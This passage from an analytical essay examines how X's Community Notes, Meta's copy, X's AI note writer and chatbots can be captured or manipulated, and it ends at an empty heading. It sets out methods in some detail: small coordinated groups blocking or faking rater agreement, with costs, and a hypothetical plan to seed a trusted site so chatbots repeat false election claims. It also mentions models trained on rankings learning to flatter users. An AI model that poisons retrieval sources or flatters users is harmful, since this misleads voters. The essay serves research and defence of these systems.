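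A faction can therefore remove a fact from the declared consensus by persuading its own supporters to doubt it. The faction needs no influence over X, and its supporters can rate every note sincerely, unlike raters who agree in advance to reject a note they know to be true. This tactic works only on facts that enough people on one side are willing to doubt, so notes about recycled war footage and fake giveaways still pass.

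Sincere disagreement of this kind isn't capture, because nobody has taken control of the system and it is applying its stated rule. It resembles the governments' veto over the climate summaries. If a political leader spreads a rumour knowing that the resulting distrust will keep corrections hidden, that comes closer to corrosive capture, because the leader intends the effect and benefits from it.

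The system's designers defend the decision to show no note when opposing sides don't agree on one. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, asks whether there is any point in showing a correct note that will not inform people. If readers find it unfair, he says, they may trust the whole system less. Baxter adds that a note without that agreement is of limited use. These concerns are reasonable, since the company created Community Notes partly because many people did not trust technology companies or the media to decide what was misleading.

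But the rule measures raters' reactions, and a post with millions of views has many readers who never rate notes. Some of them have no firm opinion about a vote count in Los Angeles and might find a link to the results useful, even if committed raters on one side would not. X could test this by showing deadlocked notes to a random sample of readers, then measuring what they believed and how much they trusted the system.

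Showing no note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Readers who expect notes may likewise assume that a post without one has been checked and found accurate. X could reduce this risk by telling readers that contributors had proposed corrections but could not agree on them. Factions could also try to trigger that label to make a sound correction look doubtful, but readers would at least know that a correction existed.

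Professional fact-checkers can compare a claim with the official record regardless of what partisans think, but many people dismiss their verdicts as biased. DiResta supports using both professional fact-checking and community notes, which often rely on professional work anyway. A platform that drops professional fact-checking loses the method that can still give an answer when one side rejects the evidence.

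### Meta's version in the 2026 midterms

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, made that choice in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme and introduced its own Community Notes, which builds on X's algorithm. X publishes the code and data for its system, but Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had published neither for theirs.

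The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November. He used a language model to sort them by subject, checked 5% of the results himself and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were about American politics.

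Some of these notes corrected false claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. This filled a gap in the old system, though fairly few notes were on politicians' posts. Many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks. Raters on opposing sides may agree that a note is helpful even if it corrects nothing.

Nobody outside Meta can say how often its rule blocked accurate notes. Meta's public page shows only about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis obtained the others from a data feed behind the page, but the feed left out every note that Meta had not displayed. DiResta could count the 51 hidden corrections in Los Angeles because X releases rejected notes along with published ones. A similar deadlock on Facebook would not appear in Meta's public data.

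Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that the company funds, said in March 2026 that Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's. In November Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis what it planned to release. The board has also said Community Notes is not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. But in September Meta began testing its version in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there too.

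## How coordinated raters can fake or block agreement

Raters who sincerely disagree can keep an accurate note off a post, and an organised group can do the same on purpose. In principle, a group can also get a bad note shown by making its accounts look like opponents who agree on it. Blocking is easier because the group has to influence only one side, while faking agreement takes support on both.

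### How few raters it takes to block a note

In the simplified model with raters at +0.8 and −0.8, a note that everyone on one side supports still needs approval from more than 48% of the raters on the other. A minority that supplies 52% of the ratings on one side can therefore block a note, even if everyone on the other side approves.

The group only has to supply half of one side's ratings on the notes it cares about, not across the whole of X, which would be very hard. Suppose a note has 37 ratings, the median for all notes. All 27 raters at +0.8 approve, as do six of the ten at −0.8, so the note scores (1 + 0.6)/2 − 0.34 = 0.46 and passes. If three members of the group, also at −0.8, then rate it not helpful, support on that side drops to six out of 13 and the score drops to 0.39, so the note stays hidden even though 33 of its 40 raters approve of it.

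Removing a note that X already displays is slightly harder. According to Selvam and colleagues, in some cases a note that reached 0.40 must fall below 0.39 before it disappears. The three hostile ratings in the example leave the score at 0.391, so the group would need a fourth.

Another of X's rules can help the group block a note. Raters can give a reason for rejecting a note, such as missing or unreliable sources, and X raises the required score to 0.50 when a note attracts many such complaints. In the simplified model, the note then needs approval from 68% of the other side instead of 48%. The rule holds back badly sourced notes, but the group can make the same complaint about a well-sourced one.

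The real system has penalties and defences that this example leaves out. When Selvam and colleagues applied the core formula to real notes, they still found that a handful of hostile ratings could take down many displayed notes.

### Simulated saboteurs

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated both the raters and the notes in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, because real ratings don't show which raters are honest. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true level of helpfulness and a political lean. They then generated 1.84 million ratings from 10,750 simulated raters and ran X's published code on them. Because they knew which notes deserved to appear, they could count the software's mistakes.

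Some of the simulated raters were saboteurs who gave low ratings to notes that were helpful enough to publish. When saboteurs made up about 12% of raters and attacked every helpful note, the software published only unhelpful ones. When they coordinated to attack only helpful notes with a particular political lean, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes. Notes that leaned the other way were almost unaffected.

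A faction would find the coordinated attack much more useful because the system would still appear to work. It would keep publishing corrections of the faction's opponents while corrections of the faction's own posts disappeared. The attack also took fewer people when honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their political lean. To suppress 90% of the targeted notes, saboteurs had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on the conditions.

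To exclude unreliable raters, X drops anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter removed nearly all the saboteurs when there were few of them. Once there were enough to change the verdicts, their ratings matched the verdicts and the filter stopped working. Truong and colleagues blame this breakdown for the system's collapse, but they got much the same results with the filter turned off, so the main weakness seems to be in the scoring.

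Even without saboteurs and in fairly favourable conditions, the simulated software left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3% of helpful notes, which suggests that many of the other omissions came from a shortage of ratings.

The simulated saboteurs had one unrealistic advantage, because they could tell which notes were truly good enough to publish. They also had a disadvantage, because the simulation scattered their ratings among the notes at random, while a real group can send its members to the same note. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so saboteurs who made up 20% of raters supplied about 18 ratings per note. X had 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, and 20% of them would be 230,000 people. A few dozen accounts could match the 18 ratings on a single post, but they could not suppress a whole party's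 notes.

Someone tracking how often notes favouring each side are published might notice a large attack. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that X's software published fell from about 20% to about 1%. But they would need a reliable way to tell which side each note favoured, and the software's own estimates can be inaccurate.

### Attempts to remove notes

The news site Indicator uncovered what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 British general election, five accounts tried to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts "not helpful". They also wrote notes arguing that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively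 during the election.

The identical wording suggests that the accounts coordinated or that one person ran several of them, but their effect is less clear. Indicator found that notes disappeared from the 84 posts at a higher rate than usual, and says the group "appears to have" caused this. But the posts came from the governing party during an election, so many other raters had their own reasons to reject the notes. Rerunning X's public code without the five accounts' ratings would help show which notes disappeared because of them.

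Nobody has established who was behind the accounts. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not respond to Indicator's requests for comment. A party could have organised the effort, but so could a few enthusiasts with five phone numbers. The group did not always succeed. Its arguments were sometimes right, so some of the notes it opposed may have deserved to disappear.

Other people have recruited raters openly. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, an X account with the same name posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim earned "helpful" status within about three hours of being proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note not helpful, and the note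 lost its status about a day later. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

It is unclear how many subscribers could rate notes or did as the channel asked. If one in 10,000 had complied, the note would have received 16 hostile ratings, which could easily have been enough to block agreement on it. Many of those raters may have sincerely believed the claim, which makes such a campaign hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

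### Displayed notes that later disappear

Notes often disappear without any known campaign. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status. Because such losses are common, the loss of one note after an appeal on Telegram is weak evidence that the appeal caused it. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health, and from posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers. Sunak's posts fit this description, so the baseline for the British case is probably higher than 30.2%.

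Displaying a note attracts more ratings. Ratings rose immediately when X displayed notes, by 17.3% for those that stayed up and by 89.5% for those that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with a note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's software without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

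They conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. In support of this, ratings became more positive on balance after display, even for notes that later disappeared. But the rerun is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the most hostile ratings would raise a bad note's score as well as a good one's. Some disappearances are probably useful corrections. A note may pass because its first few raters happened to like it, then fall back when more people judge it.

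Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. X now waits to gather more ratings on notes that have provisionally passed, so the share of notes that disappear may have changed since 2024.

A few very active raters also affect many verdicts. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran X's code on nearly five years of data without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. The number of displayed notes fell from 152,565 to 147,978. The overlap between the two sets of notes implies that about 5,800 notes disappeared and 1,200 others appeared.

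This result shows that the ten raters had influence, but it doesn't show that they misused it. Without their ratings, more notes disappeared than appeared, so on balance they helped notes get published. But the most active tenth of raters were more one-sided than others in which party's posts they defended. A faction that persuaded or paid a few such raters could affect far more notes than it could by recruiting the same number of newcomers.

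### Faking agreement between opponents

To fake agreement, a group needs accounts that X's software places on opposing sides. The software infers each rater's position from their past ratings, so someone who only rates notes as if they held a view is placed with the people who do hold it. One group could therefore use accounts that seem to disagree about politics to approve the same note. Because the accounts' inferred positions wouldn't explain their shared approval, the software would raise the note's score.

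This would be a form of synthetic consensus. Flooding a consultation with invented people usually takes many of them, but here a few accounts can work if they appear different enough.

Selvam and colleagues tested the idea on X's public data from January 2025, which included 126.9 million ratings. Their simulated accounts reached positions between about −0.4 and +0.4. The researchers then calculated how many added ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to pass the threshold of 0.40. They excluded older notes because X locks their status. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten added ratings could push past the threshold.

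| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure, 10.7% for notes in the lower half, applies if the group's accounts can take any position from −1 to +1. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0%.

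Fewer than ten ratings were not enough to get any of the lowest-scoring notes published, but notes just below the threshold were much easier to publish this way. A low score does not mean that a note is false, since X also hid 51 notes that correctly debunked the rumour about the Los Angeles vote count. A group could use the same method to publish accurate notes that one side had blocked, but it would still be presenting its own approval as agreement between opponents.

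The researchers also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. For each note, the model subtracts the global average and each rater's leniency from the ratings, then in effect fits a straight line to the results, with raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The note's score is the height of the line at position zero.

Suppose everyone who has rated a note is close to −0.5 and finds it helpful, so the line is nearly flat. A rater at −1 then rates it "not helpful". The line tilts down on the left to fit the new rating and rises at zero, which implies that the note is more popular near the centre, although nobody there has rated it. This can happen only when the existing raters are clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues call this effect arguably undesirable, and say a "not helpful" rating is only rarely the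 best way to raise a score.

By one estimate, pushing one note past the threshold could cost $30.50. This covers ten accounts, each with a phone number at $3 a month, and ten ratings at $0.05 each, which is about ten seconds' work per rating at California's minimum wage. It leaves out the work of giving the accounts false rating histories, which at the same wage would cost more than the rest of the attack. The accounts must also be at least six months old. But even ten times the estimate would be trivial for a lobby, since the American broadband industry's group spent millions on its 2017 comment campaign.

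Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for xAI, and a fifth was an intern on the team. They have an interest in presenting the problem as manageable, but they disclosed this conflict and published a weakness in their own system. They tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and only in simulation. The 10.7% and $30.50 figures therefore show how weak the formula is by itself, not how easily someone could fool the full system today.

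### Asking a sample of raters

X responded with a defence against groups that coordinate which notes their accounts rate. Contributors can rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". The software now calculates a separate score from these requested ratings alone, because a group cannot control which of its accounts X asks. If this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note.

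Selvam and colleagues give the example of randomly sampling 1% of raters for each note. To have ten accounts in the sample on average, the group would need 1,000 accounts instead of ten, so the phone numbers would cost $3,000 a month instead of $30. With 500 accounts, the group would have ten or more in the sample for about 3% of notes.

This calculation assumes that the sample is random and that everyone is equally likely to respond. If a group makes up 1% of contributors and always responds, while everyone else responds 5% of the time, the group would supply about 17% of the solicited ratings. X would therefore need to check who responds as well as whom it asks.

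X has several other safeguards. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) quotes X's announcement that it had extended its detection of coordinated contributors. When people's ratings are suspiciously correlated, the software stops those ratings from helping a note to qualify. A separate check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low needs more ratings. Both checks make it riskier to use the same accounts repeatedly. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but a group that had faked positions on both sides could easily supply them.

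Most of these safeguards can only keep a note hidden, so they make agreement harder to fake but do little to prevent blocking. They also give honest notes more ways to fail. Fake agreement is already subject to some correction, because a displayed note attracts new ratings and may soon lose its status if it is bad. Most people don't see a blocked note, so new ratings don't correct it in the same way.

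Correlation checks can help against blocking when the software discards suspicious ratings entirely, as X's sometimes does. But supporters of the same party often rate notes alike without coordinating. A strict check would exclude some of these sincere raters, while a lenient one could miss a small group like the five British accounts.

X could also use solicited ratings to counter blocking. If a random sample of raters from both sides approves a note but the note's overall score is low, organised opposition is one possible reason. X could then display the note based on the sample's ratings. Results from the smaller sample would be more likely to be wrong by chance, so X would have to wait for enough people to respond.

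### Open data and delay

Delays make notes less useful, because notes already tend to appear after most of a post's spread has happened. Raising the required score or the minimum number of ratings would make manipulation harder but delay good notes even more. Stricter identity checks would make each account harder to obtain but, as in public consultations, would also exclude some honest people.

Another option is to place raters on more than one line, so that a group would have to fake a more complicated set of differences. But Selvam and colleagues warn that the software might then treat differences in tone, writing style or humour as opposing political views. A note could qualify because people with different tastes in writing approved of it, even if they all belonged to the same party.

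X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Attackers can use them to estimate how the software will place an account. But Selvam and colleagues used the same data to find the weakness, and Nudo and colleagues used it to measure the influence of the ten most active raters. If X stopped publishing the code and ratings, attackers outside the company would have less information. But outsiders could no longer check whether anyone, including X's own staff, had manipulated a verdict.

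Publishing ratings after a longer delay would probably be a poor compromise. Attackers would lose little, because old ratings show which kinds of notes divide people. Researchers trying to expose a campaign like the one in Britain might not get the data until after the election.

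## When the platform owner writes the notes and runs the rules

X's open data lets outsiders check how ratings determined whether a note was shown, but it contains no ratings for corrections that nobody proposed. Since September 2025, AI systems have written notes alongside people, and by June 2026 X's own system was writing more than half of the notes that were shown. X writes the rules for voting on notes, and writing so many of the notes also gives it considerable agenda control, the power to decide what other people get to vote on.

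### The plan for AI writers and human raters

Shortly before X opened Community Notes to AI writers, Li, De and colleagues (2025) explained how this could work in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. People and AI systems would write notes for a single pool, and only people would rate them. The paper argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them.

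The AI writers would also learn from the ratings. A model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and software would combine the predictions into an expected note score. Developers would then train the writing model to raise that score.

Li and colleagues name four risks. A model trained to win approval might write persuasive notes that are wrong, and a better model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Human writers might lose interest, notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style, and there might be too many notes for people to rate. The proposed remedies include an open interface, so that many developers' models compete. Li and colleagues do not list the risk that the company running the system would become its largest writer.

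### Admission, quotas and access to posts

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as they stood in June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes for the company that runs X.

A new AI writer has to pass a test on its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. Another model, ClaimOpinion, predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish a note for rating,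 and 19 of those were still active.

Past success then determines how many notes a writer may submit. X calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

A new writer may submit ten notes a day. A hit rate of 10% raises the limit to 50, and 20% raises it to the maximum of 500. Tying the limit to the hit rate saves raters' time but rewards writers for avoiding subjects that divide raters. If AI writers' notes were displayed at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for scams (39%) and the 2024 American election (6.9%), and none were rated "not helpful", X's formula would allow 500 notes a day from a writer covering scams but only 28 from one covering the election. Alex Mahadevan, who built an AI writer to address political misinformation, expects it to get a low helpfulness rating (*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*).

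AI writers choose from lists of posts that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from other signals, such as people asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The smallest list has the roughly 430 posts a day with the strongest demand for a note. The largest has about 24,400 and is open only to writers whose helpful notes outnumbered their unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the previous 90 days. The typical post is about ten hours old when it reaches the smallest list but three hours old when it reaches the largest, so established writers can start much earlier.

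People rate the resulting notes under the same scoring formula as any other note. The rating form tells them that AI wrote the text.

### X's Community Writer

X's own system, the Community Writer, takes posts from the same lists. A model predicts which posts will end up displaying a note, using each post's content, the response to it, and facts about its author, such as follower count and what happened to earlier notes on the author's posts. Two versions of Grok then research each selected post, and each writes up to three drafts. One version, CN Grok, has had extra training on Community Notes data.

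ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. One model predicts how raters will judge the draft. Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third checks screenshots of the sources, for example to see whether an image that a note calls recycled appears on the page it cites.

After the Community Writer submits a note, its software checks the ratings every minute. The software can delete the note after three ratings if failure looks nearly certain, and from the fifth rating onwards it requires less certainty.

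Most posts drop out along the way. These are the figures for the largest list from 2 to 29 June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Selected by the first model | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note submitted | 8,981 |
| Note displayed | 946 |

Across all the lists, the Community Writer supplied 41% of the notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. Deleting weak notes early partly explains the low share of ratings. These figures exclude Collaborative Notes, a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Grok writes a note when a user requests one and contributors then suggest improvements (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*).

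The benefit to readers is probably large. The number of notes shown each day rose 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026, and X partly credits AI writers for the increase.

### What outsiders knew

In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind the accounts as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

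In *Briefing*, an article written with Indicator's editors, DiResta (2026) reported that six accounts run by X had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all the notes displayed. X had labelled the notes as AI-written, but outsiders did not know whose AI had written them until X published its paper and code.

The most detailed study of AI writers before that disclosure was *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) by R Street, an American think tank that favours light regulation. The study covered 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts.

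| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes displayed | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| Displayed, of those written | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, of those about politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Rated helpful, of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

These figures favour the AI writers, but AI and human writers worked under different rules. AI writers could only work on posts that users had already flagged, and X did not let them submit notes arguing that a post needed no correction, as more than a sixth of human notes did. The second-to-last row also leaves out notes on which raters were deadlocked, so it is weak evidence about the most divisive posts. When raters rejected an AI note, their most common complaint, made in about half of cases, was that the post had not needed a note, and many of these notes corrected jokes.

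R Street warned in a study that a few unknown operators might control a growing share of what users see and could introduce a consistent bias. But when it argued against new state AI laws in the same study, it stated that "small-scale operators (often individuals)" had deployed the most productive writers. R Street had no way of knowing this, and said elsewhere in the study that it could not determine who ran the accounts. X's released code lists the Community Writer's past and present accounts, so anyone can now check how many of the study's best performers belonged to X.

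### Equal rules, unequal means

X says that the Community Writer follows the same rules as other AI writers, and that it uses only the public interface, has to pass the same test and has to earn the same quotas. Nothing published contradicts this, but the same rules can suit the platform's owner much better than its competitors.

Money is the clearest example. X can run Grok and search its own posts without paying anyone. DiResta and Indicator counted about 240,000 drafts from X's accounts in June, about 3,600 of which were displayed as notes, or roughly one in 66. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an independent AI writer for three months, and their budget for AI services limited them to 1,614 notes. DiResta found that election officials sometimes explain an incident in a post on X, which a person can read but her software cannot retrieve unless she pays X for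 access.

CN Grok was trained on Community Notes data, but X prohibits outsiders from using X's content to train a foundation or frontier model. X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, but its paper does not list CN Grok among the released materials.

The limit of 500 notes a day applies to each account, not to each operator. The Community Writer made about 40,000 submissions in four weeks, or roughly 1,400 a day, which required several accounts. Li and Bakker also used several accounts, so X lets other operators do this too, but a larger operator gains more from it.

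Deletion also helps established writers. A deleted note still counts towards a writer's total, but it can't be rated "not helpful", which would lower the hit rate further. Suppose raters would approve 12 of a writer's 100 notes and reject eight. The hit rate would be 4%, which allows about 12 notes a day. If the writer deletes those eight in time, the rate becomes 12%, which allows 110. A newcomer would find it much harder to delete notes in time, because a writer needs the same record to see ratings as they arrive as to get access to the largest list.

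Being first may matter most. On posts that had notes from both people and Li and Bakker's AI writer, 66% of the human notes came first. The human notes in the study received a median of 51 ratings, and the AI notes received 22. Li and Bakker found no evidence of this gap when human and AI notes appeared at about the same time. X's formula pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero, so a late note starts at a disadvantage even if it is better. In June, the Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it competed with any other writer, and on 95% of those where it competed with another AI.

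All these advantages have ordinary business explanations, and none of them favours a political side. But they make competition, one of the safeguards in the original plan, unlikely to correct a slant in X's notes.

### What the raters can correct

A note still appears under a post only if people who usually disagree approve it, and X's accounts don't seem to get special treatment at that stage. Only about 9% of the notes they submit are displayed, which DiResta and Indicator found to be similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. If X were secretly raising its own notes' scores, that rate would probably be higher. Outsiders can also rerun the scoring code to check.

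The designers have long said the company cannot overrule raters. In their 2024 interview, Baxter and colleagues said X had no button to promote or demote a note and had never changed the status of an individual note. If something went wrong, they would take down the whole system and improve it. The only exception was for notes that broke the platform's rules. The open data makes this claim partly testable, and no source described here contradicts it.

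But the interview took place almost a year before AI writers arrived. An override button changes verdicts, while a company that writes half of the successful notes can also influence what readers see by leaving some notes unwritten. In the same interview, the designers recalled working hard on the label "Readers added context they thought people might want to know" because they wanted it to show that a note came from the people and not from the company. X's software wrote more than half of the notes displayed in June, though readers had approved them.

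Raters also need more than one note to choose from. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI writers had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need for an alternative. That may often be right, but people may also have been too busy, or decided they could not beat a note already collecting ratings. Since getting a note published encourages people to write more, losing to X's software might gradually lead them to stop writing.

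So far there is little sign of this. R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month until March 2026. The June figures imply that everyone except X wrote about 58,000 notes in four weeks, and people must have written most of them. On 30% of the posts with a displayed note, no AI had proposed one.

Human raters are a safeguard only as long as AI doesn't replace them. To help clear the backlog, R Street recommends adding AI raters trained to represent different political perspectives, with their ratings carrying less weight than people's. If X also supplied those raters, its models would write most of the successful notes and simulate some of the disagreement that the notes are supposed to overcome.

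### Learning which posts to leave alone

The model that selects posts learned from past verdicts. It selects a post if similar posts have received displayed notes, whoever wrote the notes. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but in the system's records a false claim that divided the raters looks much the same as a post that needed no correction, because neither received a displayed note.

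The model could therefore acquire a political slant without anyone intending it. Suppose one party's supporters reject nearly every note on their leaders' posts, while the other party's supporters accept about half of the notes on theirs. A model trained on those results would learn to skip the first party's leaders, even if both parties' leaders posted falsehoods equally often. Elon Musk's account is among those most at risk of being skipped, because notes proposed on his posts have rarely succeeded. The model is given data on how earlier notes on an author's posts fared, so it could learn this pattern without any instruction to protect the company's owner.

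X provides some protection against this by not applying the selection model to the smallest list, so the posts with the strongest demand for a note get past that stage. But the later filters still apply. In June the Community Writer drafted notes for 6,938 posts on that list and submitted notes for 1,969 of them.

The selection model also discards posts that deserve a note. Before selection, the largest list included 73.4% of all the posts on which people had written a successful note. After selection, it included 55.8% of them, so the model had dropped about a quarter of those it started with. People wrote notes on these posts anyway, but they may not do so for every post the model drops.

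Organised raters might exploit the same system. If a few of them were the first to rate one of X's notes, they might get it deleted before anyone else rated it. The deleted note could then join the recent failures that the software compares with new drafts, which might discourage similar notes. But the deletion model receives data on how ratings divide between the two sides, so it may give less weight to hostile ratings that come from only one side. Nobody appears to have tested this.

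### Evidence of a slant

X's owner has a motive. DiResta writes that Musk frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories, and he spread the false rumour about the Los Angeles vote count. But both human and AI writers proposed corrections to that rumour, and raters blocked them. The public data could show whether X's accounts were among those writers. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a motive alone does not establish capture, and no published evidence shows that anyone at X told the Community Writer to avoid correcting a person or a party.

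No published measurement rules it out, either. X's paper breaks its results down by topic but not by the politics of the posts, and R Street did the same for the earlier AI writers. Li and Bakker did look at the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The notes may have leaned left, or right-leaning raters may have distrusted sources such as Reuters and the BBC, which the AI cited more often than people did. However, Li and Bakker studied a different AI writer from X's.

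A proper test would start with the posts on X's lists, including those that received no note. Independent fact-checkers from different political backgrounds would identify the false ones without knowing who had posted them. Researchers would then match false posts favouring one side with false posts favouring the other that had similar reach, subjects and numbers of requests for a note. For each side, they would compare how many posts the Community Writer selected, how many it drafted notes for, how many it submitted notes on, and how many had notes that it later deleted.

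A gap at the selection stage could come from the training data. The gap would be much stronger evidence of deliberate steering if it appeared suddenly after a change to the prompts or thresholds and raters' past behaviour did not explain it. Researchers could also test the selection model on pairs of posts that differ only in the author, or run X's code with another company's language model and see which posts gained or lost a note.

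Outsiders could do part of this already. An AI writer with access to the largest list could record every post on it and later compare them with the notes in the public data. That would show which posts X's accounts had not written notes on, but X would have to publish its logs to show whether the software had ignored a post or had written a draft and rejected it. The software already stores the information it uses to judge each post, so releasing at least a random sample of the rejected posts and drafts should not be difficult.

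## Chatbots and AI encyclopedias that report what is agreed

Raters can reject a bad note on X, but when someone asks a chatbot what experts think about a vaccine, nobody votes on the reply, and usually only that person sees it. In a Pew Research Center survey from earlier in 2026, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

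### How a chatbot comes to say "most experts agree"

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. If most of the writing on a subject includes the claim that experts agree, the model will tend to repeat that claim, whether or not anyone has surveyed the experts.

The developer then trains the model on questions paired with good answers. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind they rank highly. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that this requires rules about which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and whose views deserve consideration. The people who rank answers also tend to prefer agreeable ones, so models learn to agree with their users.

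Once the model is in use, the operator gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives with every conversation. The operator may add filters that block a question or change an answer. Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they retrieve.

| Stage | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone who publishes or censors a great deal of text, and the developer who selects from it | Training a new model |
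| Tuning | The developer and the people who rank answers | Another round of training |
| Instructions and filters | The operator, or an employee with access | Editing a text or a setting |
| Retrieved pages | Website owners and whoever runs the search | Publishing a page that the search picks up |

Developers disclose only part of this process. An outsider who notices a slanted answer therefore usually can't tell which stage produced it.

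### The Ballot Brief

Web pages are the easiest of these for an outsider to influence. In October 2026 the Washington Post asked several chatbots about the coming midterm elections and looked at the sites they cited. ChatGPT cited a little-known site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%, according to passages quoted in Werdmuller (2026), *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. Anthropic's Claude at first used established voter guides run by nonprofits, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

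One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and built it with AI. The Post found many mistakes on it. The site credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this error to the newspaper. The site also merged two Californian candidates called Robert Garcia into one profile and listed the wrong committee jobs for several House members.

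None of these errors obviously helps a party, and they look like the result of mass-producing pages with little checking. Werdmuller fears a rightward slant because Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service Werdmuller calls far-right, but he gives no example of slanted content. An about page for The Ballot Brief, hosted at another address, describes it as a nonpartisan project that links to official election offices and other voter guides. A partisan site might describe itself the same way, so the page doesn't settle whether the site is slanted, but Ezrick's previous job isn't evidence of what he published.

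The percentages also overstate the site's influence, because a chatbot may cite a page for one minor detail. Still, if a chatbot cites one site in three-quarters of its answers, whoever controls that site can put a false statement into many of those answers with a few edits. A patient faction could run an accurate site until chatbots relied on it, then add false claims about a few close races in the last week before the election. It could do this without the chatbot company's knowledge, and users would read the claims in the words of an assistant they already trusted.

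### Changes to Grok's instructions

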